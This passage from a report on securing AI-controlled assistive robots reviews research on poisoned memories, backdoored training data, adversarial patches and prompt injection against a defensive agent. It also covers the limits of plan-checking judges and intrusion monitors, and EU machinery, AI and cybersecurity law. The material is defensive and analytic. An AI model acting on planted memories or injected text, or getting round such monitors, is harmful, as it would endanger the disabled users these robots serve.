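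| Judge model | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, PROTEA's extra steps mostly added false alarms, such as flagging a walk towards a bin as suspicious before the robot had thrown anything away. PROTEA helped the other three models, which had caught only 50.7% to 78.7% of harmful plans when they saw the whole plan. A maker would have to test its own judge both with PROTEA and with the whole plan. Newer models may also behave differently from the six tested.

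*Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) quotes one of the researchers calling the defence "reasonably accurate". That is fair for this dataset, but precision would be much lower in a home, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose a judge catches 94% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the judge will raise about 500 false alarms for every harmful plan it catches. At 20 plans a day, the user would face about one false alarm a day and might soon approve every flagged plan without looking.

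Altaweel and colleagues report no timings for PROTEA. It needs up to two model calls per action, so a 20-action plan could need 40 calls. One model took 1.2 seconds for a different security check. If each call took that long, 40 calls would take 48 seconds, though some checks could run while the robot was moving.

PROTEA also needs a plan written as separate actions, which a VLA model that turns images directly into movements may not produce, and an accurate description of the room. If the robot's vision system misidentifies a bottle, the judge may approve a sensible plan for the wrong medicine. In the tests, the judges were worst at detecting the loss of important items such as keys and phones, which is worrying for a robot that handles medicine.

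### Intrusion prevention inside the robot

Other defences monitor the messages between a robot's programs. RIPS, built by Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, checks which programs use each channel and what their messages contain. When a rule detects an attack, RIPS can put the robot in a restricted mode. *Towards a robotic intrusion prevention system*, by Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, describes the same principle of limiting what a robot can do while it is compromised. For an assistive robot, this is better than always cutting the power, because the robot can turn off its camera while its arm finishes backing away.

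Soriano-Salvador and colleagues tested RIPS on a TIAGo robot playing a receptionist at a party, a task with 213 message channels. They ran each test ten times:

| Attack | What RIPS watched | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| A program secretly read the camera channel | The number of programs reading the channel, ten times a second | The intruder got about 0.2 seconds of video |
| A program sent the robot to a forbidden area | Who was using the navigation channel | RIPS reacted in 0.83 seconds |
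| A message contained known malicious code | Only the channel that carried it | RIPS reacted in 0.15 seconds |
| The same malicious message | All channels except two | RIPS reacted in 3.8 seconds (median 1.1) |

At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, TIAGo can travel 1.25 metres during a reaction time of 0.83 seconds. The home arm, capped at 0.25 m/s, can move about 21 centimetres in the same time. That reaction time could be short enough to protect someone across the room, but not someone whose face is five centimetres from a fork, so RIPS cannot replace a force limit.

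The team left one channel unmonitored because it carried so much three-dimensional camera data that monitoring it slowed the whole robot. They also wrote the rules for attacks they had designed themselves and did not report a false-alarm rate. The camera rule allowed four readers, so it could raise an alarm when a technician legitimately added a fifth and could miss an attacker who took over one of the four.

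*ROSpace* (2024), a dataset for testing intrusion detectors on a ROS 2 system, uses a fairer method. The researchers first set the highest false-alarm rate they would accept, then measured how many attacks the detector caught and how quickly. The detector caught a flood of network scans after 0.18 seconds on average but took 6.74 seconds to catch another attack. The home arm could move almost 1.7 metres in that time, even at its capped speed.

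### Checks on what enters memory

*The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that a system can check a memory before storing it, when retrieving it or just before acting on it. Checking before storage prevents a rejected memory from affecting any later session, but this check can miss a false memory because it can look exactly like a true one.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a filter that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious words. The same filter blocked none of 360 plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists on a user's music account. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored memory but reduced the system's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. A filter cannot determine from the text alone whether a statement such as "the evening tablets are in the blue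 bottle" is true.

Karunanidhi also tried ranking memories by source. In simplified notation, the system retrieves the memories with the highest score

$$\text{score} = w_s\,s + w_t\,t$$

where $s$ is how closely a memory matches the question, $t$ is the trust given to the channel it came through, and the two $w$ values are weights. At the original setting, trust could outweigh a difference in similarity of no more than 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 just by resembling the question, so the defence had no measurable effect.

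A larger trust weight raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70% in a test where most outside content was harmless but unnecessary. When the correct answers came from outside, the same setting hid all of them, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. With this setting, the home arm could ignore a pharmacy's genuine message about a new dose. Karunanidhi tested a system he built himself, which makes these unflattering results more convincing. He suggests reserving a limited share of the retrieved memories for each kind of source, but has not built this.

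Attackers can also split a false claim across several memory entries or make it lie dormant until a certain situation arises. For example, "There are two medicine shelves" and "the new tablets are on the lower one" may both look harmless until the arm combines them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested 1,227 cases on ten language models. Without a defence, the poisoned memories produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Checks before storage were good at stopping single, openly harmful entries, but much less reliable against split or dormant ones.

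A stricter filter can make the memory useless. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), one filter let no poisoned entries through, but only because it rejected all 23 entries it received. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) tested a filter that discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability. At the filter's strictest setting, 40% of the paper's attacks still succeeded, and accuracy on normal questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting.

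In the same paper, Wang, Chen and Yang tested Hermes, a real agent in which the language model decides what to store in memory. They tried to plant a harmful medical recommendation by presenting it as the user's preference. The attack succeeded every time with three of the models, but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. When other software chose what to store and Claude only answered questions from it, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. A capable model may therefore be a better safeguard when it decides what enters memory than when it only uses what is already there.

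Speed is a smaller problem, since a robot arm that stores a preference after a meal can wait a second. *MEMSAD* (2026) measured 1.2 seconds per entry for a check by GPT-4o-mini and about one millisecond for a detector that looks for unusual entries. GPT-4o-mini caught every poisoned entry, but these contained obvious commands. The fast detector could handle most entries and pass doubtful ones to the language model.

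*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a language model that checks each memory again when retrieving it and keeps instructions only if they came from a trusted source. Bhardwaj's system lowers a writer's trust score after suspicious entries and blocks writers who score below 0.3. In a synthetic test, it blocked no honest writers. When a writer turned hostile after 100 good operations, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25. But that fall took repeated bad entries, and a single false entry about a dose could harm someone before the writer is blocked. The arm should therefore confirm any change to medicine with the pharmacist or a carer, even if the source appears trustworthy.

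### AI-run defence

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI agents that find and combine flaws within hours. They propose giving robots defensive AI agents that would learn what normal operation looks like and respond to departures from it. These agents would also write, test and install repairs, such as replacing a shared password or closing a debugging service, and warn other robots in the fleet.

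SharkNinja took more than four months to fix a flaw that exposed its vacuums, and a defensive agent might have fixed it much sooner. But the study tested an AI attacker, so it doesn't show that the proposed defence works. Many of the flaws the study found also had simpler fixes, such as requiring a login.

The main objection to a defensive agent is that an attacker can target it. The agent has to read network messages, device names and logs, and an attacker can write text into all of them. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, the attacker gains control of a program with permission to change the robot's software. An attacker could also gradually shift what the agent classifies as normal operation, much as hostile corrections shift a learned speed. Fleet warnings could then spread one robot's false alarm to thousands of homes.

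PROTEA has a similar weakness, since Altaweel and colleagues assume the judge is trustworthy. If the planner and judge use the same compromised model, they may fail together. Using models from different suppliers would reduce this risk, although both could still rely on the same false description of the room.

A safer design would limit the defender's powers. It could block a suspicious connection, alert a carer or request that the arm back away. It could suggest a repair, but the arm would install only repairs signed by the maker, and no message from the defender could raise the speed cap. An attacker who fooled the defender might still interrupt the user's lunch, so the user would also need a switch that lets her continue eating under the fixed limits.

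## EU machinery law for robots that change their own behaviour

In 2021, EU law still dealt with a care robot's physical safety and its cybersecurity under separate rules. Product safety law covered injuries from moving parts. The Cybersecurity Act had created a framework for security certificates, but these were voluntary for robot makers. This division worked badly for robot arms, because an intruder who raises an arm's speed setting creates the same danger as a faulty motor controller.

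*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires makers from 20 January 2027 to design machines that withstand foreseeable attacks as well as faults, and to limit what machines can learn on their own. Security certificates remain optional, but a machine certified under a recognised EU scheme is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the certificate covers.

Machines placed on the market before that date remain subject to the 2006 directive. A home robot arm sold in December 2026 could therefore keep learning for years without having to meet the new requirements, unless someone later made what the regulation calls a substantial modification to it.

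### Which robots count as machinery

The regulation defines machinery, roughly, as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, assembled for a specific application and with a drive system other than human or animal effort. It doesn't use the word "robot", but Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, compares this definition with the international standard definition of a robot and concludes that robots will regularly count as machinery unless an exclusion applies.

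The regulation excludes many of the robots people already own, because it does not apply to household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi meets both conditions, so the Ecovacs vacuums involved in the clearest recorded attacks on users would probably be excluded, as would the Shark vacuums. Electrically operated furniture is still covered, so a motorised armchair has to meet requirements that a robot vacuum with a camera does not. Separate exclusions for audio and information technology equipment apply to most voice assistants.

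The home arm is harder to classify. Few people would call a wheelchair-mounted feeding arm a household appliance, even though it works in a kitchen, and it may also be a medical device, which has its own rules. The law excludes research machines specially designed for temporary use in laboratories, but that exclusion does not clearly cover a prototype that somebody uses to eat at home for five days.

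### Tampering and foreseeable attacks

If the arm counts as machinery, its maker must meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III. Section 1.1.9 covers corruption of hardware, software and data, and section 1.2.1 covers control systems.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the home arm |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation (1.1.9) | A stranger's phone cannot connect by Bluetooth and move the fork |
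| The maker must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them from accidental or intentional corruption (1.1.9) | The arm rejects an altered copy of the program that enforces its speed limit |
| The machine must show at any time which software it needs to operate safely (1.1.9) | A carer can look up the installed version |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, legitimate or not (1.1.9) | The arm records that someone raised the speed through the app |
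| Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that lead to a hazardous situation (1.2.1) | A flood of false messages does not make the arm swing |

Several robots that researchers attacked would have had trouble meeting the requirement in the first row. The Hypershell exoskeleton, for example, accepted connections from any Bluetooth device in range.

The scope of the last row depends on what a maker should foresee, and the regulation does not list attacks. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers writing about AI in machinery, say that makers must assess risks against current technical standards even if there are no harmonised standards yet, and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. On that basis, a maker could hardly call printed patches or poisoned demonstrations unforeseeable, since researchers have published tests of both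 on real robot arms.

Section 1.1.9 does not clearly cover a backdoor planted through training data. The model in the arm may be exactly the file that the maker signed, because the attacker corrupted only the data used to train it. The phrase "software and data" might include training data, but the text does not mention it. Section 1.2.1 applies more clearly, because it concerns whether the control system withstands the attack, wherever the attack began.

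The requirements also cover only health and safety. A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health, so an intruder who silently films the user in her bedroom does not clearly create one. Mahler reads the duty to assess risks as covering psychological stress from meeting a robot. On that reading, the duty could cover a robot that shouts abuse, but it would still be difficult to apply to a camera that nobody notices.

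Manufacturers asked for more time to meet the cybersecurity provisions, but in April 2026 the European Commission foresaw no delay, according to its draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group endorsed a chapter of official guidance covering section 1.1.9 and the two points of section 1.2.1 on malicious attempts and logs. The guidance is not binding, and the chapter omits the point most relevant to learning.

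### Limits on what a robot may learn

Point 1.2.1(d) requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

The ten hostile corrections in the earlier example took the home arm to about 0.36 m/s, above the 0.25 m/s that the user's therapist considers safe. If speeds above 0.25 m/s are hazardous for her, an arm that can learn to move at 0.36 m/s breaks this rule even if no one attacks it. The maker does not have to distinguish an attacker from a rushed carer, because the rule concerns the resulting setting, not the motive behind it. A fixed speed cap outside the learning software would be a simple way to comply, but there is no such simple cap for choosing between two medicine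 bottles.

Further duties apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. In its risk assessment, the maker must include hazards it can foresee at the time of sale from the way it intends the behaviour to evolve. This is manageable for Nanavati and colleagues' arm, with its seven known movements, but much harder for a VLA model that receives fleet updates.

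Mahler objects that users often decide, at least in part, what a robot does and where, and that they change their minds. A software update or a new robotic hand may also require a wider range of action. He leaves the problem to future standards.

The home arm's maker doesn't know the layout of the flat, but it can still limit the arm's space by fixing a boundary relative to the wheelchair and letting the user choose positions inside it. Tasks are harder to limit because a VLA model accepts almost any sentence as an instruction. If the maker defines the task as "feeding, and fetching items from a shelf", the arm should refuse to follow a hostile sign with other instructions, but it should also refuse to scratch the user's nose. If the maker writes "help with daily activities", the arm may do both, and the limit hardly restricts an attacker.

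The regulation also requires such machines, where relevant, to tell operators what they plan to do and why. An arm that announced "I'm fetching the blue bottle" before moving would give its user a chance to stop it. This helps when the arm has misread a label, but less when an attacker can change what the arm says.

Annex III allows the different kinds of stop that assistive robots need. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode and halt the dangerous process "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must trigger or permit safeguard movements, so the home arm could withdraw the fork before stopping.

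### Records for one year and five years

Makers must enable a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and the log must cover five years from each upload. For self-evolving systems, they must also enable recording of how software-based safety systems reach their decisions, and keep that data for one year.

These records may lack evidence needed to investigate an attack. If the home arm has a fixed speed controller, its records might show that it reduced a requested speed from 0.60 m/s to 0.25 m/s, but the one-year rule does not clearly require a record of why the policy requested 0.60 m/s. If an attacker had planted a false memory 14 months earlier, the decision data from that time would also be past the one-year retention period. The five-year log might help, but the regulation does not specify whether a spoken correction counts as an "intervention".

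The records exist only to show national authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. This regulation gives the home arm's user no right to find out who raised the arm's speed. Mahler notes that other laws might require disclosure once the data exist. He adds that the regulation doesn't mention data protection law's limits on keeping personal data.

### When an outside body must check the robot

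Conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements. Most machinery manufacturers do it themselves, but those whose products fall into the categories in Part A of Annex I must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the work. The notified body may examine a sample of the design, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check a single unit.

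Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour. It also includes machines with built-in systems of this kind, but the notified body then assesses only those systems.

A part needs outside assessment only if it involves machine learning and performs a safety function. The home arm's VLA policy moves the fork to feed the user, which is not a safety function. It would probably not need outside assessment, even though it is the part that poisoned demonstrations would corrupt. A camera program that stops the arm when a hand gets in the way does perform a safety function. The rule gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions, which is good for security, but it leaves them to assess the rest of a learned system themselves.

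The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or any trained model, even one whose parameters no longer change. The table gives the probable consequences for different parts of the home arm.

| Part of the home arm | If the term covers only learning after delivery | If it covers any trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in speed controller with fixed rules | Maker assesses | Maker assesses |
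| VLA policy with no safety function | Maker assesses | Maker assesses |
| Built-in hand detector, fixed after training | Maker assesses | Notified body |
| The same fixed detector, bought as a separate safety component | Notified body, unless its maker fully follows suitable harmonised standards | Notified body |
| Hand detector that keeps learning in the flat | Notified body | Notified body |

The fourth row differs from the third because Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people. Makers can assess these devices without a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. No harmonised standard for AI is available under the regulation yet, so the dispute over the term may make little immediate difference to detectors sold separately.

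Cristal Standards' *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues for the wider meaning, on the grounds that a fixed model's behaviour still emerged from learning and so has much of the same unpredictability. The article cites "expert interpretations" without naming any. Its author is a director at Intertek, a company that sells AI assessments and would gain work from this reading.

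The regulation's preamble, which Mahler quotes, offers a better argument for the same conclusion. It justifies the stricter rules by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A fixed model depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. It can also contain a backdoor, as OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA did in the poisoning experiments.

The wording, however, favours the narrower meaning. A model that cannot change after delivery isn't evolving in any ordinary sense, and Annex III refers to a learning phase and to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Mahler himself ties the term to self-learning and gives the example of robots that improve from their own experience. A court therefore seems slightly more likely to adopt the narrower meaning, though the wider one would protect users better. A cautious maker of a machine with a learned hand detector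 would go to a notified body without waiting for a ruling.

Industry groups had asked the EU to postpone the rules on outside assessment of AI safety functions. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed this and called Annex I clear about self-evolving behaviour. Makers later dropped the request from an updated position paper in March 2026, without giving reasons, according to IBF Solutions. The ETUC's claim of clarity is hard to accept, because the experts drafting the official guide reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions in the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) and still had not agreed on a text in October.

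Even a notified body could miss a backdoor, so it might contribute most by asking where the training data came from and who had access to it.

### When a learned change creates a new manufacturer

A person who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. A change counts as substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it happens after the machine reaches the market or enters service, by physical or digital means;
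- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Most learning does not meet the second condition because the manufacturer planned for it. The following cases are hypothetical, and the answers are interpretations of the legal text, not rulings.

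| Change to the home arm | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The user's corrections raise its speed from 0.20 to 0.23 m/s | No, because the maker planned for this |
| The maker sends a fleet update that it announced at the time of sale | Probably not, but its original risk assessment should have covered such updates |
| A care company retrains the arm to help lift people out of bed | Probably yes, because lifting adds hazards and needs more strength and stability |
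| The user teaches it to shave her | Possibly, but she does not become a manufacturer, because she is a non-professional changing her own machine for her own use |
| An attacker's corrections raise its speed to 0.36 m/s | Probably not, if resetting the speed removes the danger |

The result in the last case is sensible. If the attacker's change counted as a substantial modification, a literal reading would make the attacker the manufacturer, which would not help the person in the wheelchair. If it does not count, the question is whether the original maker met its duty to prevent the arm from learning a hazardous speed.

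The fleet update is more troubling because a maker could describe its plans for learning so broadly that almost any later change seems planned. Makers must assess foreseeable hazards from intended evolution, which should discourage this, but the requirement covers only what they could foresee at the time of sale. By April 2026, the guide's drafters had held two meetings on substantial modification and reported "slow progress".

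### The move out of the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation was written to work alongside the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is one of certain products, or a safety component of one, and that product needs third-party assessment. As Mahler explains, a learned emergency stop would have had to meet both laws.

Since 27 July 2026, the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few parts of the Act apply, such as the rule for classifying systems as high-risk and a provision on real-world testing.

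The Commission must instead write those duties into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which amend parts of a law without a full new legislative procedure. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a web page that reproduces the provisions, these acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

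News and web searches in early December 2026 found no draft delegated act. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to an act, and either can extend this to four, so the Commission would have to adopt the act by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Makers would then have only a few months to prepare.

### Feedback loops and data poisoning

The delegated acts must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, among other requirements. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it addresses attacks on learning systems far more directly than anything now in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

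For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In such a loop, a system's biased outputs become inputs that shape its later behaviour. Suppose the home arm records every finished meal as a success. If the user finishes because she is hungry, even when the fork comes too fast, the arm learns that fast approaches work and makes more of them, then records those meals as successes too. This loop can start without an attacker, but an attacker could also trigger it with a few false corrections.

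Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on:

- training data, as when Bühler and Schutera added false recordings to SmolVLA's dataset;
- pre-trained components, such as the public models in which Zhou and colleagues planted backdoors;
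- inputs, such as Wang and colleagues' printed patches;
- confidentiality, as well as attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

The article does not mention memory poisoning. A false note in a robot's memory about a user's evening tablets, for example, changes no model parameters and may never enter a training dataset. The general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs should cover such attacks, but the Commission could remove the doubt by naming long-term memory in the delegated acts.

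Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. If the Commission copies this rule into machinery law, it should keep a separate duty to address feedback loops, because a robot arm can learn bad behaviour from its own actions without any security breach.

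### A gap in protection or a single set of rules

The ETUC argued in Social Europe in August 2026 that the amendment leaves workers in a "two-year limbo". It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record of why. It says harmonised standards can set out how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one, and it fears the transfer will produce a weaker version of the AI Act's safeguards.

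In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that with the change, a maker should no longer need separate assessments for an AI component and the whole machine. It says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not eliminate them, but accepts that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

The saving may be smaller than this suggests. Before the amendment, Mahler explained that the AI Act already let a maker follow the machinery procedure and include the AI requirements in the same assessment, so the ETUC is right that the old arrangement had ways to avoid duplication. But some overlap was real, as Mahler found that both laws required human oversight and records in different terms. Machinery law required data on safety decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act required event logs to be kept for at least six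 months. One set of rules could remove such differences, which would help a small company building an assistive arm.

The limbo is also less of a change than the ETUC implies. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then even if machinery had remained subject to them. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) describes the amendment as a change in how AI-enabled machinery will be assessed, with no immediate new duties for all machinery. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own limits on learning will apply from January 2027. The ETUC overlooks some of these limits when it says the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, although it is correct about data poisoning.

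The ETUC's better point is about what happens if the Commission is late or leaves something out. Under the old arrangement, the duties would have started automatically on the set date. Now they depend on an act the Commission has not published, and if it is still missing in August 2028, the AI Act's duties will not apply to machinery in its place. An automatic fallback to the AI Act would have avoided this loss of protection.

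The ETUC also worries that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as the forklift's brake. The final wording makes this unlikely. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Makers will still have to work with two definitions, because machinery law keeps its own. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the new wording, only the AI Act's definition counts when deciding whether a component is high-risk.

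For the home arm, the condition about third-party assessment matters more than the definition. Its VLA policy could count as a safety component under the AI Act because its failure could injure the user. But an arm with fixed limits and no learned safety function doesn't need assessment by a notified body, so the policy would not be high-risk and the new duties on data poisoning would not cover it. If the maker adds a learned hand detector, a notified body must assess the arm, but only for the detector. The maker might then have an explicit duty to protect the detector's training data from poisoning, but not the training data of the VLA policy, which picks out the user's medicine.

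## Rules for connected products, medical devices and liability

Machinery law deals with injury, so it does little to protect the home arm's user from a hacker who secretly films her bedroom. EU cybersecurity law would cover such an attack, but only if the arm is not a medical device. Medical devices have their own rules, which are weaker in at least one respect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security duties for makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It excludes every product covered by the Medical Device Regulation, on the grounds that medical device law already addresses cybersecurity.

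Which law applies depends largely on the maker's stated purpose. Under EU law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for certain medical purposes. These include compensating for a disability, so the home arm almost certainly qualifies. If the company sold the same arm to everyone as a kitchen helper, the Cyber Resilience Act would apply instead.

| Product | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
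| Home arm sold to people with paralysis | Medical device |
| Exoskeleton sold for rehabilitation | Medical device |
| Exoskeleton sold for hiking | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Cyber Resilience Act |
| General-purpose voice assistant for the home | Cyber Resilience Act, "important" product |
| Connected toy robot that talks or films | Cyber Resilience Act, "important" product |

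Makers of "important" products of this kind need an outside assessment unless they fully apply recognised standards or certification. Makers of most other products can do the assessment themselves. Building a voice assistant into a kitchen robot does not by itself make the whole robot "important".

### Reporting duties since September 2026

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies to manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report two kinds of event to a national security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms the start date. The reporting platform opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

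| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of the maker becoming aware | Within 24 hours of the maker becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. The PIN flaw in Ecovacs vacuums would probably have met this test if the intruders who took over vacuums in 2024 used it. The Shark flaw probably would not have met it, because the researcher who found the flaw took over only vacuums he had bought. SharkNinja could therefore have left it unfixed for four months without having to report it under this rule.

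The maker must also tell affected users about the vulnerability or incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If it fails to do so in time, the national security team may tell them instead. This would help someone like Daniel Swenson, who learned of the hack on his vacuum when the vacuum made a noise.

The reporting duties cover products already in people's homes, including those sold years ago. The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but on a literal reading its article on fines applies only from 11 December 2027, after the reporting duties begin. Even then, authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

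### Full duties from December 2027

The remaining duties apply to each unit placed on the market from 11 December 2027. A kitchen robot sold before then has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it.

In the meantime, a separate EU measure covers most Wi-Fi robots. Since August 2025, it has required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks and personal data. Medical devices are exempt from this measure too.

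The table applies the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act to the kitchen version of the arm.

| Duty from 11 December 2027 | What it could mean for the kitchen arm |
|---|---|
| Secure settings by default, with a way to reset the product | No shared factory password, and a way to erase what the arm has learned |
| Protection from unauthorised access | A valid account does not give access to other people's arms |
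| Protection of data, commands, programs and settings from changes the user has not authorised | The arm rejects a speed change sent by a stranger |
| Availability of essential functions, even after an incident | The arm can still do basic tasks when the cloud is down |
| Collection of only necessary data | It does not keep video of every meal without a reason |
| Records of relevant internal activity, with an opt-out | The owner can see who changed a setting |
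| Security updates without delay, normally free | The maker fixes a known flaw promptly |

The maker's own cloud service counts as part of the product if the robot needs it for one of its functions. A company therefore could not comply by securing the robot alone. The Shark vacuums, for example, were exposed because checks were missing in the cloud.

Two of these duties could work against the user after an attack. A full reset would remove a hostile correction, but it would also remove honest ones and perhaps the evidence of the attack. An owner who has opted out of activity records may have no such evidence. Saving any records first and then restoring a version from before the attack would be safer than a full reset.

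The maker must turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out, so someone about to eat could delay an update until after the meal. The maker must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so a customer should not have to accept a retrained policy to get a login fix.

The maker must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. If people normally keep a robot arm for 12 years, five years of support would be too short. Each security update must remain available for ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

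A company that is about to close must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't have to find someone to take over the updates. This is a serious omission for products that people depend on, because flaws discovered after the company closes may go unfixed.

The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists scope, open-source software and substantial modification among the guidance's main subjects. The guidance is not binding, but authorities are expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

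### Whether a model's weakness is a vulnerability

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition seems broad enough to include a robot policy's susceptibility to a printed patch. From December 2027, a maker must sell its products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" if its risk assessment shows that the requirement applies.

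Read literally, this rule could keep many VLA robots off the market. Wang and colleagues showed the weakness in a test on a real robot arm, so a maker that used the same model could hardly deny knowing about it.

A vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A maker could argue that an adversarial patch that worked in a laboratory would fail in a customer's kitchen, but it should have to support that claim with tests on its own robot. The act also requires makers to limit the impact of incidents. A fixed speed controller would do that even if an attacker could still fool the policy. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a robot with a known weakness that could no longer cause serious harm.

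The act covers poisoned training data less clearly. Makers must exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free software. Suggested checks include reviewing a component's update history and searching public vulnerability databases, but neither would reveal a new backdoor. The act defines components as hardware or software, and software as computer code, so a dataset of robot recordings may not count as a component. The maker's general risk assessment should still cover the dataset.

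People who publish a free model and don't make money from it usually have few duties under the act. Most of the responsibility falls on the company that builds a product with the model. This is sensible, since that company chooses the model and decides how fast the arm can move, but it may have no way of learning where the model's training data came from.

### EU rules for assistive medical devices

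The Medical Device Regulation already contains binding security requirements. Makers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and set minimum IT security measures. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. More detailed EU guidance, available since December 2019, is voluntary.

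The requirement on unauthorised access is well suited to an attack that changes an exoskeleton's motor settings, but less so to an intruder who uses the home arm's camera while the arm works normally. Data protection law covers the recordings, but different authorities enforce it and they apply different tests.

The larger gap is in reporting. Medical device makers must report serious incidents, defined by harm or possible harm to health. Because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, cyber incidents that do not threaten patients or public health can go unreported under both laws, as the software company ICS points out. A vacuum maker that learns of intruders exploiting a flaw to film customers must send a warning within 24 hours. The home arm's maker has no such deadline, even though the arm's camera films a woman who cannot leave the room. The maker might still have to report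 a breach of personal data within 72 hours.

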